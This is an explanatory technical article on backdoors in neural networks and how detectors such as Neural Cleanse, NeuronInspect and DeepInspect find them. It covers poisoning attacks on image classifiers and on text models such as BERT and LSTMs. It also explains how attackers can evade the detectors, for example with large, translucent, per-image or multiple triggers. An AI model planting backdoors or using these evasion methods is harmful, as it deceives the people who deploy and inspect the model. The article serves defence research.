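# Detecting backdoors in neural networks, from DeepInspect to interpretable detectors for text models

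## What a backdoor is and what a detector has to decide

A backdoor in a neural network, often called a trojan, is a hidden rule that makes the network give an output chosen by an attacker whenever a certain pattern, the trigger, appears in its input. On other inputs the network behaves as its user expects. Backdoor detection means trying to tell a network with such a rule from a clean one, usually without having trained the network or seen the trigger. Because training a large network is expensive, many users download a finished model or pay another company to train one, and whoever trained it could have tampered with it.

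Early work on detection dealt with classifiers. A classifier takes an input, such as a photograph of a road sign, and returns one number for each class it can recognise. The numbers lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1, so users read them as confidence scores, and the class with the highest score becomes the label. The network computes these scores through layers of arithmetic, and the adjustable numbers in that arithmetic are its weights. A training algorithm sets the weights by going through labelled examples, measuring how far the network's scores are from the labels, and adjusting the weights to shrink the gap. It fits whatever patterns the examples contain, including any that an attacker has planted.

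### A road sign and a film review

Chen, Fu and colleagues (2019) tested *DeepInspect*, one of the first backdoor detectors, on backdoored models. One was a classifier for GTSRB, a German traffic sign benchmark with 43 classes and pictures of 32 by 32 pixels. The trigger was a white square, four pixels wide, in the bottom right corner. When they added the square to pictures of other signs, the model assigned 98.9% of them to class 18, the target class. This percentage is the attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs on which the model gives the target output.

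In text, the trigger can be a single word instead of the square. Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020), in *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, planted a backdoor in BERT, a pre-trained language model, which they then trained further to sort film reviews into positive and negative. One of their test sentences calls a film lifeless, and the model's confidence that the sentence was positive was 0.10%. Adding the meaningless string "cf" before "lifeless" raised it to 100%. They chose rare strings because a common word such as "the" would set off the backdoor in innocent reviews and reveal the attack. The victim's further training would also probably overwrite whatever the attacker had attached to a common word.

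A trigger can also look perfectly ordinary. Dai and Chen (2019), in *A backdoor attack against LSTM-based text classification systems*, used the sentence "I watched this 3D movie" and longer versions of it, which an attacker can slip into a review wherever they fit. (An LSTM is a kind of recurrent network, one that reads a text word by word.)

Backdoors are easy to confuse with adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly so that an untampered network gets them wrong. According to *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao et al., 2019), which introduced the detector that DeepInspect was designed to improve on, a backdoor trigger works on arbitrary images, whereas an adversarial change works only on the particular image an attacker computed it for. Someone also has to put the backdoor into the model before the trigger can work.

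### Why test accuracy does not reveal a backdoor

People usually check a classifier by measuring its accuracy on a test set, a collection of labelled examples from outside the training data. The road-sign model of Chen and colleagues scored 96.1%, which would give a user no reason to suspect a backdoor. A test set ten times as large would not reveal it either, because none of the photographs would have a white square in the corner.

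Even comparing the model's accuracy with that of a clean version would reveal little more, and users seldom have a clean version. Wang and colleagues trained two classifiers on the same traffic signs, one with a backdoor and one without. Their accuracies were 96.51% and 96.83%, a difference of about 40 images in a test set of roughly 12,600. A backdoored model can also be slightly more accurate than the clean one. In *BadNets*, the paper that brought backdoor attacks to deep learning, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) built a backdoored classifier of handwritten digits whose average error on clean images was 0.48%, compared with 0.50% for the clean version. In the attack they describe, the client accepts a model only if it reaches a certain accuracy, so the attacker trains it to reach that accuracy.

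Guessing triggers at random is not practical either. A patch of four by four colour pixels holds 48 values with 256 levels each, so there are more than 10^115 possible patches for a single position in the image. The odds are somewhat better than one in 10^115, since a backdoored network often responds to patterns that only resemble the real trigger. Random trials will still almost never find such a pattern, but a systematic search can exploit the network's tolerance for inexact matches.

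### The two attacks behind the early detectors

Neural Cleanse and DeepInspect both faced the same two attacks in their tests, and their results make sense only with those attacks in mind.

In BadNets, the attacker takes a random share of the training images, stamps the trigger on copies of them, labels the copies with the target class and trains the network on the mixture. The attacker keeps the architecture the client ordered, so the backdoor exists only in the weights. Gu and colleagues first tried this on digits, with a single bright pixel as one of the triggers, and then on American road signs, with triggers about the size of a Post-it note. The model classified more than 90% of the stop signs with a trigger as speed-limit signs. The researchers also stuck a real yellow Post-it on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the model classified it as a speed-limit sign with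 95% confidence.

BadNets comes in several versions. In one of the digit experiments, the trigger made the network classify one chosen digit as another. In a second, it made the network classify every digit as the next one up, so there was no single target class. The tests of Neural Cleanse and DeepInspect mainly used a third version, in which the trigger makes the network assign inputs of every class to the same target class. A detector that looks for signs of this third version may well miss the other two.

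Liu, Ma and colleagues (2018), in *Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks*, started from a harder position. Their attacker has downloaded somebody else's finished model and has none of the data behind it. The attack has three steps:

1. The attacker picks a shape and a place for the trigger, then picks a neuron inside the network with strong connections to the layer before it. An optimisation procedure adjusts the pixels within the shape until that neuron responds strongly. In the worked example its value climbs from 0.1 to 10.
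2. To replace the missing training data, the attacker starts from a neutral image (for a face recogniser, the average of many faces) and alters it until the model is confident that it shows a given person. Repeating this for every class yields a stand-in training set, although most of the images look nothing like the people concerned.
3. The attacker retrains the later layers of the network on the stand-in images, with and without the trigger. The plain images keep their labels and the stamped ones get the target label.

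This lowered a face-recognition network's accuracy by 2.6 percentage points. The trigger then worked on 95.5% of images from the model's original data and on all of the outside images. According to the times Liu and colleagues report, the whole process took about three and a half days on a laptop, nearly all of it for the second step. They also attacked a sentence classifier, using a five-word trigger in a 64-word input, and reached 90.8% success on the original data.

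BadNets leaves behind a poisoned training set, even if the user never sees it, whereas the attack of Liu and colleagues changes only the model and leaves the original training data unchanged.

### Three questions that are easy to confuse

Papers on backdoor defence address at least three questions: whether a model has a backdoor, whether a given input carries a trigger, and whether a given training example is poisoned. Answering one tells us little about the others.

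A defender judges the model once, ideally before deployment, and needs no triggered input or poisoned example to do so. The University of Idaho's *Lecture 10 Defenses against Poisoning Attacks* (2023) describes model inspection as the more realistic setting for this reason. It is also the hardest of the three to start on, because the defender has nothing from the attacker except the model's weights, or perhaps only its outputs.

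A detector that judges inputs works while the model is running. According to Chen and colleagues, most earlier detection work took this approach, assuming that the model was infected and trying to identify the inputs that carried the trigger. Such a detector can catch an attack as it happens, but it has nothing to find until the attacker uses the trigger, so a month without detections is no evidence that the model is clean.

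A defender needs access to the training data to judge training examples. The method in *Mitigating backdoor attacks in LSTM-based Text Classification Systems by Backdoor Keyword Identification* (2020), for instance, finds and removes poisoned texts from a classifier's training set without needing a second dataset known to be clean. But a poisoned example may not look poisoned. In *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models* (2020), the trigger was the film title "James Bond: No Time to Die", and the attackers used 50 poisoned training examples that did not contain it, so searching the training set for the title would not have found them. The model still classified negative reviews containing the title as positive in 49% of cases, while ordinary validation accuracy fell by no more than 0.1 percentage points.

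Poisoned training data and a backdoored model also don't always occur together. Liu and colleagues' attack produces a backdoored model from clean training data. Dai and Chen found that their attack worked only 57.5% of the time when 0.5% of the training reviews contained their five-word trigger sentence, but 96.8% of the time when 2% did. It is not obvious what a detector should report about the first of these models, which was trained on poisoned data but only partly learned the rule.

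### What the defender can see

What a detector can do depends on its access to the model. With white-box access, the defender can read the weights, the activations (the values inside the network as it processes an input) and the gradients. The gradients are most useful for trigger inversion, the search for an input change that would act as a trigger. They show how to change each pixel slightly to raise the score of a suspected target class, so the search can follow them instead of trying changes blindly.

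With black-box access, the defender can only send inputs to the model and read its outputs. If the outputs include confidence scores, small changes to the input produce small changes in the scores, and the defender can use many queries to estimate the gradients it cannot compute directly. If the model returns only its final label, the defender learns something only when a change flips the label, and most small changes don't. A detector that needs only labels can be used on almost any model, including one behind a company's web service, but it gets far less information from each query.

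Detection methods also differ in what they assume the defender has to work with. Wang and colleagues assume that the defender has the network and a set of correctly labelled samples. Chen and colleagues object that training data often contain personal information, so suppliers seldom hand them over with the model. Their defender has no clean data, and knows only the size of the input, the number of classes and the confidence scores for any query. Some other methods need a comparison model known to be clean, or a collection of clean and backdoored models to learn from. Two detectors may therefore get the same score on the same benchmark even though one had a much harder problem to solve.

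### Counting the errors

A detector's false-positive rate is the share of clean models it flags, and its false-negative rate is the share of backdoored models it misses. Most detectors compute a score for each model and flag those above a threshold, so raising the threshold lowers the false-positive rate but raises the false-negative rate. In the invented example below, someone tests a detector on 50 backdoored and 200 clean models at three thresholds.

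| Threshold | Backdoored models flagged (of 50) | Clean models flagged (of 200) | False-negative rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 30 | 2 | 40% | 1% |
| Medium | 45 | 10 | 10% | 5% |
| Low | 49 | 60 | 2% | 30% |

Researchers often compare detectors without choosing a threshold by reporting the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This curve plots the share of backdoored models caught against the share of clean models flagged, for every threshold. If we plot the three rows of the table as points, add the two end points where the detector flags nothing and everything, and join them all with straight lines, the area is about 0.96. This means the detector scores a random backdoored model higher than a random clean one about 96% of the time. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

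A high AUROC is of limited help to someone judging a single model, because that person also needs a threshold, and a threshold that worked on the researchers' models may be wrong for a different kind of model.

The false-positive rate also matters more when backdoors are rare. Suppose 100 of the 10,000 models in a repository have a backdoor. At the medium threshold, the detector catches 90 of them but also flags 5% of the 9,900 clean models, or 495, so about 85% of its alarms are false. An input filter with the same false-positive rate would block one clean input in twenty for as long as the system runs.

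Some false alarms come from properties of the clean networks themselves. Gu and colleagues mention earlier work on universal adversarial perturbations, which are single patterns that make an honestly trained network misclassify many different images. A detector that finds a pattern pushing most images into one class must therefore also show that the pattern is abnormal for that network before reporting a backdoor. In both Neural Cleanse and DeepInspect, the test is how small the pattern is.

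## Neural Cleanse and the search for the smallest trigger, 2019

Neural Cleanse searches, for each class, for the smallest fixed change that makes a classifier assign any input to that class. It then checks whether one class needs an unusually small change, which suggests a backdoor. In a clean traffic-sign classifier, a change that makes every photograph register as a stop sign has to hide whatever made the other signs recognisable, so it will probably cover a good part of the picture. If the classifier has a backdoor with the stop sign as its target class, a white square of four by four pixels may be enough. Wang and colleagues call this a shortcut into the target class.

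Wang and colleagues write the idea as an inequality. If T is the trigger for target class t, and δ(i) is the smallest change that moves all inputs into class i, then

δ(t) ≤ |T| ≪ δ(i) for every other class i.

The left half is nearly true by definition, because if the trigger sends every input to class t, the smallest change with that effect cannot be larger than the trigger. The right half is an assumption that can fail in two ways. An attacker may use a large trigger, despite the risk that people will notice it, and a clean network may happen to have one class that is easy to reach.

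### Reconstructing a trigger for each class

Neural Cleanse describes a candidate trigger by two arrays. The pattern Δ holds a colour for every pixel. The mask m holds a number between 0 and 1 for every pixel, which sets how far the pattern replaces the original image x:

x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · Δ

A mask value of 1 replaces the image's pixel with the pattern's, and a value of 0 leaves the pixel unchanged. The triggers in the two early attacks used only these two values. The search also needs the values in between because it improves the mask in small steps, following the gradient.

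For a suspected target class t, the search looks for the mask and pattern that minimise the following sum over a set of clean images:

ℓ(t, f(x′)) + λ · |m|

Here f(x′) is the classifier's scores on the altered image, and ℓ is the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the score for class t. The loss is about 4.6 when the classifier gives class t a score of 0.01, and about 0.01 when the score is 0.99, so minimising it pushes the altered images into class t. The term |m| is the L1 norm of the mask, the sum of all its values. A solid patch of four by four pixels has a norm of 16. Without this term, the search could cover each image entirely with a picture of a stop sign.

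The weight λ balances the two aims. If λ is too low, the search returns large triggers, and if λ is too high, the search returns small ones that don't work. Neural Cleanse adjusts λ during the search so that the trigger moves more than 99% of the clean images into class t.

As a result, the search tends to find a working trigger for every class, including those without a backdoor, so a high success rate is not evidence of a backdoor. *CLIP-Inspector* (2026) tested this on CLIP, a model that matches images with text, and found that the reconstructed triggers worked on more than 99% of images for clean and backdoored classes alike. It concludes that Neural Cleanse cannot tell the two apart, but its own figures don't clearly support this. The mask for the target class had a smaller norm in all four backdoored models (574 to 4,896) than in the clean one (9,875).

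### Deciding when a trigger is too small

After the search, the defender has one trigger size per class and needs a rule for deciding whether any of them is abnormal. Neural Cleanse uses the median absolute deviation (MAD). The defender finds the median size, takes each class's distance from it, and then takes the median of those distances. The usual measure, the number of standard deviations from the mean, works badly here because an extreme value inflates the standard deviation and so looks less extreme than it is.

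Suppose a classifier has seven classes with trigger sizes of 12, 50, 55, 60, 64, 70 and 81 (invented numbers). The median is 60. The distances from it are 48, 10, 5, 0, 4, 10 and 21, and their median, the MAD, is 10. The anomaly index of a class is

|size − median| / (1.4826 × MAD),

which for the smallest trigger gives 48 / 14.826, or about 3.2. Measured the usual way, the same trigger would lie only about two standard deviations below the mean.

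In a normal distribution, half of all values lie within 0.6745 standard deviations of the median, so the MAD equals 0.6745 standard deviations. Multiplying it by 1.4826 gives one standard deviation. Neural Cleanse flags a class if its index is above 2 and its trigger is smaller than the median. It classifies the model as backdoored if it flags any class.

Wang and colleagues write that an index above 2 means a probability of more than 95% that the class is an outlier, and that an index above 3 means a probability of more than 99.7% that the model is infected. The second claim does not follow, because these percentages describe how rarely a value drawn from a normal distribution would land so far out. The probability that a flagged model has a backdoor also depends on how common backdoors are and how many classes the defender tested.

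The more classes a clean model has, the more likely it is to be flagged by mistake. If the trigger sizes for clean classes followed a normal distribution, each class would have about a 2.3% chance of falling more than two standard deviations below the median. If the classes were also independent, the chance that at least one did so would be about 21% for a clean model with ten classes and 63% for one with 43. These figures are only a rough guide, because real trigger sizes are not normally distributed (they cannot be negative, for example). *UMD* (2023), a later detector, uses a threshold that depends on the number of values tested, because a constant one easily produces false detections when there are many.

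*Detection of Backdoors in Trained Classifiers Without Access to the Training Set* (2019) uses a significance test instead of the MAD. It fits a distribution to the trigger sizes least likely to come from a backdoor, then calculates the probability that the most extreme of all the sizes would be at least as extreme as the one observed. If the fitted distribution is right, flagging models when this probability is below 5% should wrongly flag 5% of clean models.

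Qiu, Ma and colleagues (2022) proved in *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* that the MAD test cannot work with only two classes. The median of two trigger sizes lies halfway between them, so both are equally far from it, and that distance is also the MAD. The index is therefore always 1/1.4826, or about 0.67, however small the trigger. A classifier that sorts reviews into positive and negative would always pass the test.

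### Results on six backdoored classifiers

Wang and colleagues tested six backdoored image classifiers. They made four with BadNets, using a white square that covered roughly 1% of the image as the trigger and poisoning 10–20% of the training data. The other two were face recognisers that Liu and colleagues had backdoored with their own attack and shared. The table gives the norms of the real and reconstructed triggers, and the number of classes that Neural Cleanse flagged besides the true target.

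| Model | Classes | Real trigger | Reconstructed trigger | Other classes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 10 | 16 | 12.0 | 0 |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 43 | 16 | 14.7 | 0 |
| YouTube Face | 1,283 | 25 | 22.8 | 23 |
| PubFig (faces) | 65 | 576 | 171.1 | 0 |
| Trojan Square (faces) | 2,622 | 3,481 | 311.2 | 1 |
| Trojan Watermark (faces) | 2,622 | 3,598 | 574.2 | 0 |

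All six backdoored models had an anomaly index above 3, and the matching clean models were all below 2. In *NeuronInspect*, Huang, Alzantot and Srivastava (2019) ran Neural Cleanse on their own clean traffic-sign classifier and got an index of 1.42.

The experiment included only five different clean models, because the two models from Liu and colleagues started from the same clean network. A detector that wrongly flagged 30% of clean models would still clear all five about one time in six.

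The 23 extra classes in the YouTube Face model are also more worrying than Wang and colleagues suggest. They argue that these classes really are more vulnerable than the rest, and that repairing them lowers accuracy by less than 1%. That is reasonable if the model has a backdoor anyway. But these 23 classes crossed the cutoff without a backdoor, and one such class is enough for Neural Cleanse to flag a clean model as backdoored.

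In the BadNets models, the reconstructed trigger appeared in the same place as the real one and looked roughly like it. In the other two models, it appeared elsewhere, looked different and was smaller than the real one, by about eleven times in one model and six times in the other. Liu and colleagues' attack retunes particular neurons. Wang and colleagues think this makes the network respond to a wide range of patterns, and that the search finds the smallest of them. A defender can therefore use Neural Cleanse to detect a backdoor without learning what the attacker's trigger looks like.

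Besides white-box access, the method needs clean images. Wang and colleagues first used the training images, then repeated the detection with half of the test images. Both times, they separated all the backdoored models from the clean ones. The search has to run once per class. For YouTube Face, it took 14.6 seconds per class on one graphics processor, or 5.2 hours in total, and for the largest models a full analysis could take up to 17 days.

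Neural Cleanse stopped the search early for all classes, then completed it only for the 100 with the smallest triggers and another 100 chosen at random to estimate the spread. This cut the time for YouTube Face to 1.3 hours and left the anomaly index almost unchanged, at 3.92 instead of 3.91.

### Other networks, other error rates

Neural Cleanse did much worse in later tests on other architectures. *Stealthy Backdoors as Compression Artifacts* (2021) reports that it flagged six of ten clean traffic-sign classifiers built on MobileNet, a compact network design. This is close to the 63% a normal distribution would predict for 43 classes, though with ten models the match may be luck. The paper also reports AUROCs above 0.8 for ordinary backdoors in every setting it lists. So the anomaly index can rank backdoored models above clean ones fairly well even where a fixed cutoff of 2 is of little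 use.

Qiu and colleagues trained a clean and a backdoored version of four large architectures on each of two datasets, GTSRB and CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes). The trigger covered only 3.5% of the image, well within what Neural Cleanse should handle, but the method classified both versions correctly in only one of the eight pairs. It flagged both models in two pairs and neither in the other five. As the networks got deeper, the gap between the clean and backdoored indices tended to shrink, and the reconstructed triggers increasingly resembled features of the target class more than the real trigger. With one model of each kind, chance could explain some of these errors, but it is unlikely to explain failures in seven of eight pairs.

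### Attacks that hide the target class

Wang and colleagues also looked for attacks that would defeat their method. Replacing the white square with random colours made no difference to detection, but enlarging the trigger did. On traffic signs, the index fell below 2 once the square grew beyond 14 by 14 pixels, about a fifth of the image. The limit was 18% of the image for digits and 39% for YouTube Face. They attribute this difference to the number of classes, because with more classes it takes a larger change to move every input into a clean class, so a larger trigger can still be detected.

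A trigger can also have a large norm and still be hard to see. A mask with a value of 0.1 at every pixel of a 32-by-32 image has a norm of 102, more than six times that of the solid four-by-four square. When Huang and colleagues spread a translucent trigger over the whole image, Neural Cleanse gave the model an index of 1.44 and failed to detect the backdoor.

An attacker can also hide a target class by backdooring more classes. If many classes have small triggers, the median falls and the MAD grows, so none of the small triggers looks unusual. Detection became unreliable on traffic signs once more than eight of the 43 classes had their own backdoor. The search still found smaller triggers for all the backdoored classes than for the clean ones, so someone looking at the reconstructed triggers might have noticed an attack that the outlier test missed.

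Several triggers for the same class hinder repair more than detection. When the triggers were nine white squares in different positions, one run found and removed only one. Three rounds of detection and repair reduced the success rate of all nine to below 5%.

Some backdoors work only on inputs from certain classes, like the BadNets backdoor that turned a single digit into another. The standard search may miss them because it looks for a change that works on inputs from every class. Wang and colleagues suggest searching each pair of source and target classes separately, which worked in their one test, on digits. But with 43 classes, this requires 1,806 searches instead of 43.

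Attackers can also give every image a different trigger, which no single mask and pattern can represent. *BARBIE* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2025) tested Neural Cleanse against such an attack, with thresholds chosen to keep false positives under 5% on the models used for tuning. Neural Cleanse caught 28% of the backdoored models trained on digits and none of those trained on three other image datasets.

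### Heatmaps instead of triggers

Huang and colleagues proposed NeuronInspect, which detects backdoors from heatmaps instead of reconstructed triggers. For each class, it computes a heatmap of how strongly each pixel of a clean image raises that class's score. They expected the heatmap for a target class to highlight a small, compact area that stays the same from image to image, even without a trigger. They combined measures of these three properties into one number per class and applied the same MAD test with a cutoff of 2.

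On traffic signs, NeuronInspect identified the target class in all 20 backdoored models, which had triggers of up to 14 by 14 pixels. Neural Cleanse missed five of these models and flagged only wrong classes in two more. NeuronInspect also took less than a tenth as long. Its index for a clean traffic-sign model was 1.34, but a clean digit model reached 1.77, not far below the cutoff.

NeuronInspect's result depends on how it combines its three measures. In a test on one backdoored model, two of them failed to detect the backdoor on their own, and the third flagged two clean classes along with the target. Huang and colleagues used different weights for digits and traffic signs, and a defender with a new kind of model and no backdoored examples would have little basis for choosing the weights. NeuronInspect still needs gradients and clean images.

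## How DeepInspect reconstructs triggers without training data, 2019

Neural Cleanse needs clean images, which someone who downloads a finished model may not have. DeepInspect, which Chen and colleagues published the same year, generates its own images from the model it inspects. Like Neural Cleanse, it assumes that a backdoor's target class needs an unusually small trigger, but it searches for triggers differently and uses a different outlier test.

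Chen and colleagues describe poisoned training examples as points close to ordinary examples of other classes but labeled as the target class. Training on them extends the model's region for the target class almost to those ordinary examples, so a small change is enough to move them into it.

DeepInspect builds substitute images, trains a second network to produce triggers for every class, and then checks whether any class has abnormally small triggers. It needs no clean model for comparison and assumes nothing about the kind or amount of poisoned data the attacker added to the training set.

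### Building the substitute images

The substitute images come from model inversion, a technique that works backwards from a class to an input. For each class t, the defender looks for an image x that minimises

c(x) = 1 − f(x; t) + AuxInfo(x),

where f(x; t) is the model's confidence that x belongs to class t. If the model gives an image a confidence of 0.2, the first part of the cost is 0.8, and it approaches 0 as the model becomes certain. AuxInfo is an optional penalty for images that break some constraint the defender knows about, for instance that neighbouring pixels usually have similar colours.

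Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart (2015), in *Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures*, developed model inversion as an attack on privacy. They tried to recover a person's face from the person's name and a face recogniser trained on that person's photographs. They started from a blank image and ran gradient descent for up to 5,000 steps, stopping early if 100 steps brought no improvement. Their models recognised 40 people from small black-and-white photographs. With the simplest model, which had no hidden layers, a reconstruction took 1.4 seconds on average, and people hired online could often pick the right person out of five photographs. The two models with hidden layers took 11 and 21 minutes and produced blurred or faint faces.

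Chen and colleagues mostly inspected much deeper networks, so their substitute images probably look even less like real ones. That matters less for detection than for spying on people, because detection doesn't require anyone to recognise the images. Liu and colleagues' attack also relies on substitute images that look little like the people they represent, and its backdoors still work on real photographs.

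Substitute images must meet other conditions, which Dong, Yang and colleagues (2021) set out for a later detector in *Black-box Detection of Backdoor Attacks with Limited Information and Data*. The real trigger must work on the images, because otherwise nothing would lead the search to it. Few other changes should move all the images into the target class. The images must also be spread over all the classes. If the model already assigned nearly all of them to one class, the search would find a tiny trigger for that class whether or not the model had a backdoor. DeepInspect meets this last condition by running the inversion for every class. In their timing experiments, Chen and colleagues recovered five images per class, or 215 for the traffic-sign model and 13,110 for a face recogniser with 2,622 classes.

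### One generator for all classes

Neural Cleanse runs a separate search for each class. DeepInspect instead trains a single network, the generator, to produce triggers for whichever class the defender names. The design comes from generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which a generator learns to make images while a second network, the discriminator, learns to tell them from real ones. A conditional GAN also gives the generator a label, so it can produce images of a particular kind.

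DeepInspect's generator, G(z, t), takes a list of random numbers z and a class t, and returns a trigger with the same shape as an input image. The inspected model D takes the place of the discriminator. Its weights stay fixed, so the contest of an ordinary GAN disappears and only the generator learns. The aim is that for any substitute image x,

D(x + G(z, t)) = t.

In each round of training, DeepInspect picks a class at random, generates a trigger for it, adds the trigger to substitute images and runs the results through the model. It then adjusts the generator's weights to reduce a loss with three parts.

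The trigger loss measures how far the model is from choosing the intended class:

L_trigger = E[nll(D(x + G(z, t)), t)]

Here E is the average over the substitute images, and nll is the negative log-likelihood, the same measure as the cross-entropy loss in Neural Cleanse.

The adversarial loss comes from ordinary GAN training:

L_GAN = E[mse(D_prob(x + G(z, t)), 1)]

The mean squared error, mse, is the average squared distance between the model's output and 1. Chen and colleagues include this term so that D cannot distinguish the altered image from the original. That makes sense in an ordinary GAN, where the discriminator returns the probability that an image is real. A traffic-sign classifier has no such output, and they do not define D_prob further. If D_prob means the confidence in class t, this term pushes the generator in the same direction as the trigger loss and does not make the altered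 images look natural.

The third part limits the size of the trigger:

L_pert = E[max(0, ‖G(z, t)‖₁ − thres)]

The L1 norm ‖G(z, t)‖₁ adds up the absolute changes to all the pixel values. The defender chooses the threshold, thres. If the threshold is 30, a trigger with a norm of 50 has a penalty of 20, while triggers with norms of 29 and 5 have no penalty. Chen and colleagues call this a soft hinge loss. In Neural Cleanse, shrinking the mask always lowers the penalty, but here shrinking the trigger lowers it only until the norm reaches the threshold.

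The generator minimises the weighted sum

L = L_trigger + γ₁ · L_GAN + γ₂ · L_pert.

Chen and colleagues choose γ₁ and γ₂ so that the generated triggers work at least 95% of the time. As with Neural Cleanse, the search can find working triggers for clean classes too, so only a trigger's size is evidence of a backdoor. Neural Cleanse can adjust its weight λ separately for each class, but DeepInspect's generator uses the same γ₁ and γ₂ for every class. If the triggers for one class work 99% of the time and those for another only 95%, the difference in success rate may explain part of any difference in size.

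The two methods also represent triggers differently, with Neural Cleanse replacing pixels through a mask and DeepInspect adding a pattern to the image. These approaches have nearly the same effect in the corner of a handwritten digit image with a black background. In a photograph, the amount needed to turn a pixel white depends on its original brightness, so a single added pattern can reproduce a white square exactly only if pixel values are capped at full brightness.

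Because the generator also takes random numbers as input, it can produce many different triggers for the same class. Chen and colleagues describe this as learning a probability distribution over triggers. The fixed square in BadNets is a special case where the distribution has only one value.

A generator for large images needs more layers, and Chen and colleagues found that training one took too much computation and was too unstable. For the three models that take colour images of 224 by 224 pixels, they added an auto-encoder, which consists of an encoder network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and a decoder network that rebuilds the image from that list. They trained the auto-encoder on the substitute images and put the decoder between the generator and the inspected model, so the generator only had to produce the compressed form of a trigger.

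This makes the search easier but restricts which triggers the generator can produce. A decoder trained only on blurred synthetic images may be poor at drawing a sharp square. It is also unclear what the size then means, because the formula for L_pert, taken literally, measures the generator's own output. That output is now the compressed list, and a small change in the list can alter many pixels.

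### The one-sided outlier test

Once the generator can produce triggers for every class, DeepInspect compares their sizes. Only an unusually small trigger points to a backdoor, so Chen and colleagues measure the spread on the small side alone. Their test is a variant of the median absolute deviation that Neural Cleanse uses:

1. Find the median m of all the sizes.
2. Keep only the classes whose size is below m, and take each one's distance from m.
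3. Take the median of those distances and multiply it by 1.4826, as Neural Cleanse does, to estimate the standard deviation.
4. Divide each class's distance by this estimate. The result is its deviation factor.

As in Neural Cleanse, the cutoff is 2, and one flagged class is enough to classify the model as backdoored.

Suppose a model has ten classes with trigger sizes of 4, 38, 40, 41, 43, 44, 45, 47, 50 and 52 (invented numbers). The median is 43.5. Five classes lie below it, at distances of 39.5, 5.5, 3.5, 2.5 and 0.5, and the median of those distances is 3.5. Multiplying that 3.5 by 1.4826 gives about 5.19. The smallest trigger therefore has a deviation factor of 39.5 / 5.19, or about 7.6, and DeepInspect flags its class. The next smallest has a factor of about 1.1, so its class is not flagged.

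Neural Cleanse's two-sided test gives the same result for these sizes. The tests give different results when the large triggers vary a lot in size, or when several classes have small triggers. The table gives the smallest trigger's score in each case, again with invented sizes.

| Trigger sizes | Two-sided score | One-sided score |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 38, 40, 41, 43, 44, 45, 47, 50, 52 | 7.6 | 7.6 |
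| 4, 38, 40, 41, 43, 44, 70, 85, 100, 120 | 1.7 | 7.6 |
| 4, 5, 6, 41, 43, 44, 45, 47, 50, 52 | 5.3 | 0.7 |

In the second row, four clean classes are hard to reach. Their large triggers inflate the two-sided estimate of the spread until the backdoor no longer looks unusual, while the one-sided test ignores them. In the third row, three classes have very small triggers. They make up most of the five classes below the median, so the one-sided test treats small triggers as normal and misses all three. An attacker who can give several classes their own triggers therefore needs fewer such classes to defeat the one-sided test than the two-sided one.

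Neural Cleanse's test cannot work on a model with two classes, and DeepInspect's one-sided test needs at least six before it can flag anything at the usual cutoff. With two or three classes, only one trigger size can lie below the median, so its score is always 0.67. With four or five classes, at most two sizes can lie below the median. The median of their two distances from it is the average, which is at least half of the larger distance, so no score can exceed 2/1.4826, or about 1.35. All the models that Chen and colleagues tested had ten or more classes.

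Chen and colleagues also use the hinge loss as the test statistic, so the test measures only how far a trigger exceeds the threshold. Subtracting the same threshold from every size would not change the deviation factors, but the hinge loss also counts any trigger below the threshold as 0. With a threshold of 35, the sizes in the first row become 0, 3, 5, 6, 8, 9, 10, 12, 15 and 17. The smallest trigger then has a deviation factor of only about 1.6, and the test misses the backdoor. A threshold too close to the trigger sizes of the clean classes can thus hide the difference the test depends on.

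Chen and colleagues say that a cutoff of 2 corresponds to a significance level of 5%, which is roughly the chance that a normally distributed value falls more than two standard deviations from the mean in either direction. A one-sided test at 5% would use a cutoff of about 1.64, so for a single class their cutoff is stricter than they say. For a whole model it is much looser, because the risk of a false alarm grows with the number of classes, as it does for Neural Cleanse.

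### Is DeepInspect a black-box method?

In the abstract, Chen and colleagues call DeepInspect the first black-box detector of its kind. They suggest that a third party could offer it as a service, with access only to the model's programming interface. They assume that the defender knows only the input size, the number of classes and the confidence scores for any query, and argue that recovering the triggers does not require "any information about model internals".

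The procedure itself doesn't fit. Chen and colleagues minimise the inversion cost by gradient descent, which requires knowing how the model's confidence changes with each pixel. Training the generator requires the same information. To find out how to change one of the generator's weights w, the training algorithm multiplies two quantities:

∂L/∂w = (∂L/∂x′) · (∂x′/∂w), where x′ = x + G(z, t).

The second factor measures how the weight affects the altered image, and the defender can compute it because the generator is the defender's own network. The first measures how the altered image affects the loss, and computing it in the usual way means working backwards through every layer of the inspected model. Training doesn't change that model's weights, but the defender still needs to read them for this calculation.

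A defender with only confidence scores could estimate the missing factor by finite differences. This means querying the model once with the original image, then once more for each pixel value after changing that value by a small amount h:

∂c/∂xᵢ ≈ [c(x + h·eᵢ) − c(x)] / h

Here eᵢ is an image that is 1 at position i and 0 everywhere else. One gradient takes d + 1 queries for an input with d values. Fredrikson and colleagues used about 3,100 gradient steps per face on their model with a single hidden layer, so the table below shows how long 3,000 steps would take for one image at 1,000 queries per second.

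| Input | Values | Queries per gradient | Time for 3,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit, 28 × 28 | 784 | 785 | 39 minutes |
| Traffic sign, 32 × 32 × 3 | 3,072 | 3,073 | 2.6 hours |
| Photograph, 224 × 224 × 3 | 150,528 | 150,529 | 5.2 days |

At that rate, producing five images for each of 2,622 faces would take nearly 190 years, not counting the time to train the generator. Training also requires a gradient for every image in every step, so one step with a batch of 64 digit images would take 50,240 queries.

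In 2015, Fredrikson and colleagues tried a black-box version of their model inversion attack. It changed each pixel in both directions, so it needed about twice as many queries as the one-sided method. The attack worked well on the model without hidden layers and took about a minute. For the other two models, where each query took about 70 milliseconds, they calculated that reconstructing one face would take 50 to 80 days. When they rounded the confidence scores to the nearest 0.05, the face was no longer recognisable, and at 0.1 the attack produced no image. A web service could therefore stop this kind of inversion by rounding its scores.

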